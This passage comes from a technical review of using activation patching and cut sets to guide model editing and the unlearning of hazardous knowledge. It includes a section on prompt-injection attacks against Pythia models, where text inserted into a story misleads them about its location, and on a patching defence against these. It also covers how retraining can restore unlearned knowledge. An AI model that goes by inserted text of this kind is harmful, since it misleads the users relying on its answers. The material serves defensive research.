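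Cut sets explain why the source would be a better target. Suppose lookup site L supplies a fact, site E1 turns it into the end of a sentence, and site E2 turns it into a multiple-choice answer. On sentence prompts alone, {L} and {E1} are both minimal cut sets and look like equally good targets. Across both kinds of prompt, the minimal cut sets are {L} and {E1, E2}, so blocking E1 leaves the fact available through E2. Probes support this account, since they showed that the early layers still represented the original sport almost perfectly after edits guided by causal tracing.

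The retraining result comes from one task. On the other tasks, relearning was either too easy or too hard to distinguish the methods, and when the researchers changed every athlete in a sport at once, most choices of component did about equally well. The lookup also spans several MLP layers, so it isn't a small site. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that existing methods barely change the weights that encode a concept and mostly suppress their use, whereas directly disabling those weights removes the knowledge.

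Patching in both directions has also guided unlearning of dangerous knowledge. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) compared hazardous questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity with harmless ones on the same topics. They scored each part of a model by adding its noising effect to a weighted denoising effect, then changed only the weights in the highest-scoring parts. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 62.1% to 38.9%, and the model kept 95.8% of its general performance. Training the whole model to forget reduced accuracy on those questions about as much, but kept only 87.4% of general performance.

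Recovery was also slower, although enough retraining brought back some of the knowledge. The choice of site can't fully explain these results, because the method also avoids changing weights in directions that matter for other tasks. There was also no narrow bottleneck, since the top fifth of the parts accounted for only 47% to 58% of the total causal effect in the three models tested.

### A defence against prompt injection

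Interventions may work better when they repeat the operation that identified the site. For example, Variengien and Winsor used request-patching, which replaces the last token's vector at a middle layer with one from another prompt, to protect a model from misleading text inserted into a story. They saved the vector from one trusted prompt that asked for the city in a story, then copied it into prompts that might contain an attack.

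One attack used a statement that the next story took place in another city. Another used a Russian sentence, repeated seven times, that placed the story in the wrong city. Each attack worked mainly on one of the two models.

| Model | Inserted text | Accuracy without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | None | 97% | 100% |
| Pythia-410m | Announcement of another story | 0% | 70.5% |
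| Pythia-12b | None | 100% | 98% |
| Pythia-12b | Repeated Russian sentence | 15.5% | 97.5% |

The defence doesn't require knowing the right answers, and a person has to check only one prompt. It also does little harm when there is no attack. But the overseer must already know which question the model should answer, because the swap overwrites whatever the user asked. The defence also doesn't protect the other half of the computation, so an attacker could still change the facts in the story. The researchers tested only one question, with one-word answers, and wrote the attacks themselves, so nobody was trying to get around the defence.

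### Side effects as a cut-set problem

To avoid side effects, a correction has to block every path that produces the unwanted behaviour while leaving at least one path open for each wanted behaviour.

Suppose the behaviour in the original four-site example is unwanted. Its minimal cut sets are {A}, {W} and {H1, H2}. A wanted behaviour takes a different fact from site B, copies it through H1 or a third head, H3, and also finishes at W, so its minimal cut sets are {B}, {W} and {H1, H3}.

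| Sites blocked | Unwanted behaviour | Wanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stops | Continues through H1 or H3 |
| W | Stops | Stops |
| H1 and H2 | Stops | Continues through H3 only |

Patching the unwanted behaviour gives A and W the same score, although blocking A is harmless and blocking W is not. Only patching the wanted behaviour as well would reveal the difference.

Sometimes no clean block exists. To preserve a wanted behaviour, the researcher has to leave at least one of its path sets intact, but can block every other site. The unwanted behaviour survives only if the remaining sites include one of its own path sets. Suppose a model lies by working out the truth and then reversing it. A clean block on lying could be possible, because telling the truth doesn't need the parts that do the reversing. But the researcher couldn't block the model from knowing the truth and still leave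 it able to lie in this way, because the lie depends on that knowledge. If there are many wanted behaviours, the researcher has to leave a path set for each, and together those sites may be enough for the unwanted one. A correction that changes one direction within a site can sometimes separate behaviours that blocking the whole site cannot.

Real models share parts between tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the Mary and John task with one that lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one of them. In GPT-2 medium, 25 of the 32 most important heads were the same for both tasks. Many of the heads that copy the right name also copy the right colour, so removing them to stop the model from naming people would probably damage its answers about colours too. The study ranked heads by patching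 and didn't test removing them, and backups might limit the damage.

Changing a few shared parts can also have a large effect. GPT-2 medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right, partly because heads that suppress the wrong name in the other task were not suppressing the wrong colours. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the circuit behave more as it does on names, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. Changing such heads for a different purpose could do comparable harm to another task that uses them. Changing the 28 neurons that Llama uses for both months and ordinary addition carries the same risk.

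Qian and colleagues include side effects when choosing which weights to change. For each group of weights, they predict how a small unlearning step would affect the target ($e_F$), knowledge to retain ($e_R$), other protected behaviour ($e_P$) and unrelated behaviour ($e_N$):

$$\text{score} = \frac{e_F - \max(e_R, e_P, 0)}{|e_N| + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If we ignore it, a group with a forgetting effect of 5, damage of 4 and an unrelated change of 1 scores 1, and a group with values of 3, 0.5 and 1 scores 2.5. Ranking groups only by their effect on the target would favor the first group.

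In tests on fictitious authors, this score, combined with a late check on whether to change the selection, did better than ten alternatives in 19 of 20 comparisons. But its lead over randomly chosen weights was less than 0.01, compared with up to 0.30 over the weakest method. Random choice, which doesn't try to locate knowledge, also did better than seven of the other nine alternatives.

### What a fair comparison would measure

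To find out whether patching helps, researchers would need to tune the same kind of intervention separately at a patched site and at random sites of the same size. They would then need to compare the damage at an equal effect on the target, since a stronger intervention usually does more damage. Das and Roy's results allow a comparison of two methods at nearly equal effect. When their method changed 1% of the weights in Qwen3-8B, accuracy on hazardous questions fell to 41.2% and the model kept 96.1% of its general performance. A method that trained the whole model both to forget the hazardous material and to retain other knowledge reached 41.3% accuracy and kept 91.2% of general performance.

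The effect also has to survive self-repair. A researcher can test this by letting all later layers respond to the intervention, then removing other components to see whether any of them are now sustaining the behaviour. Retraining attacks instead test whether someone can restore the behaviour by changing the weights. An intervention could pass either test and fail the other. Guo and colleagues come closest to a full comparison, with random components, new question formats, retraining and a general knowledge exam, but they didn't look for backup components that compensate within the same forward pass.

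Tests for side effects should include tasks that use the same components, because a general test can miss specific damage. For instance, removing heads in Gemma-2-2B made the model agree with false beliefs far more often without reducing its accuracy at judging statements. Researchers should also check whether wanted behaviours have lost their backups. In the example above, blocking H1 and H2 makes H3 a single point of failure for the wanted behaviour, but an ordinary test would show no change because the behaviour still works. To find the weakness, researchers would have to keep H1 and H2 blocked and remove the remaining components one at a time.
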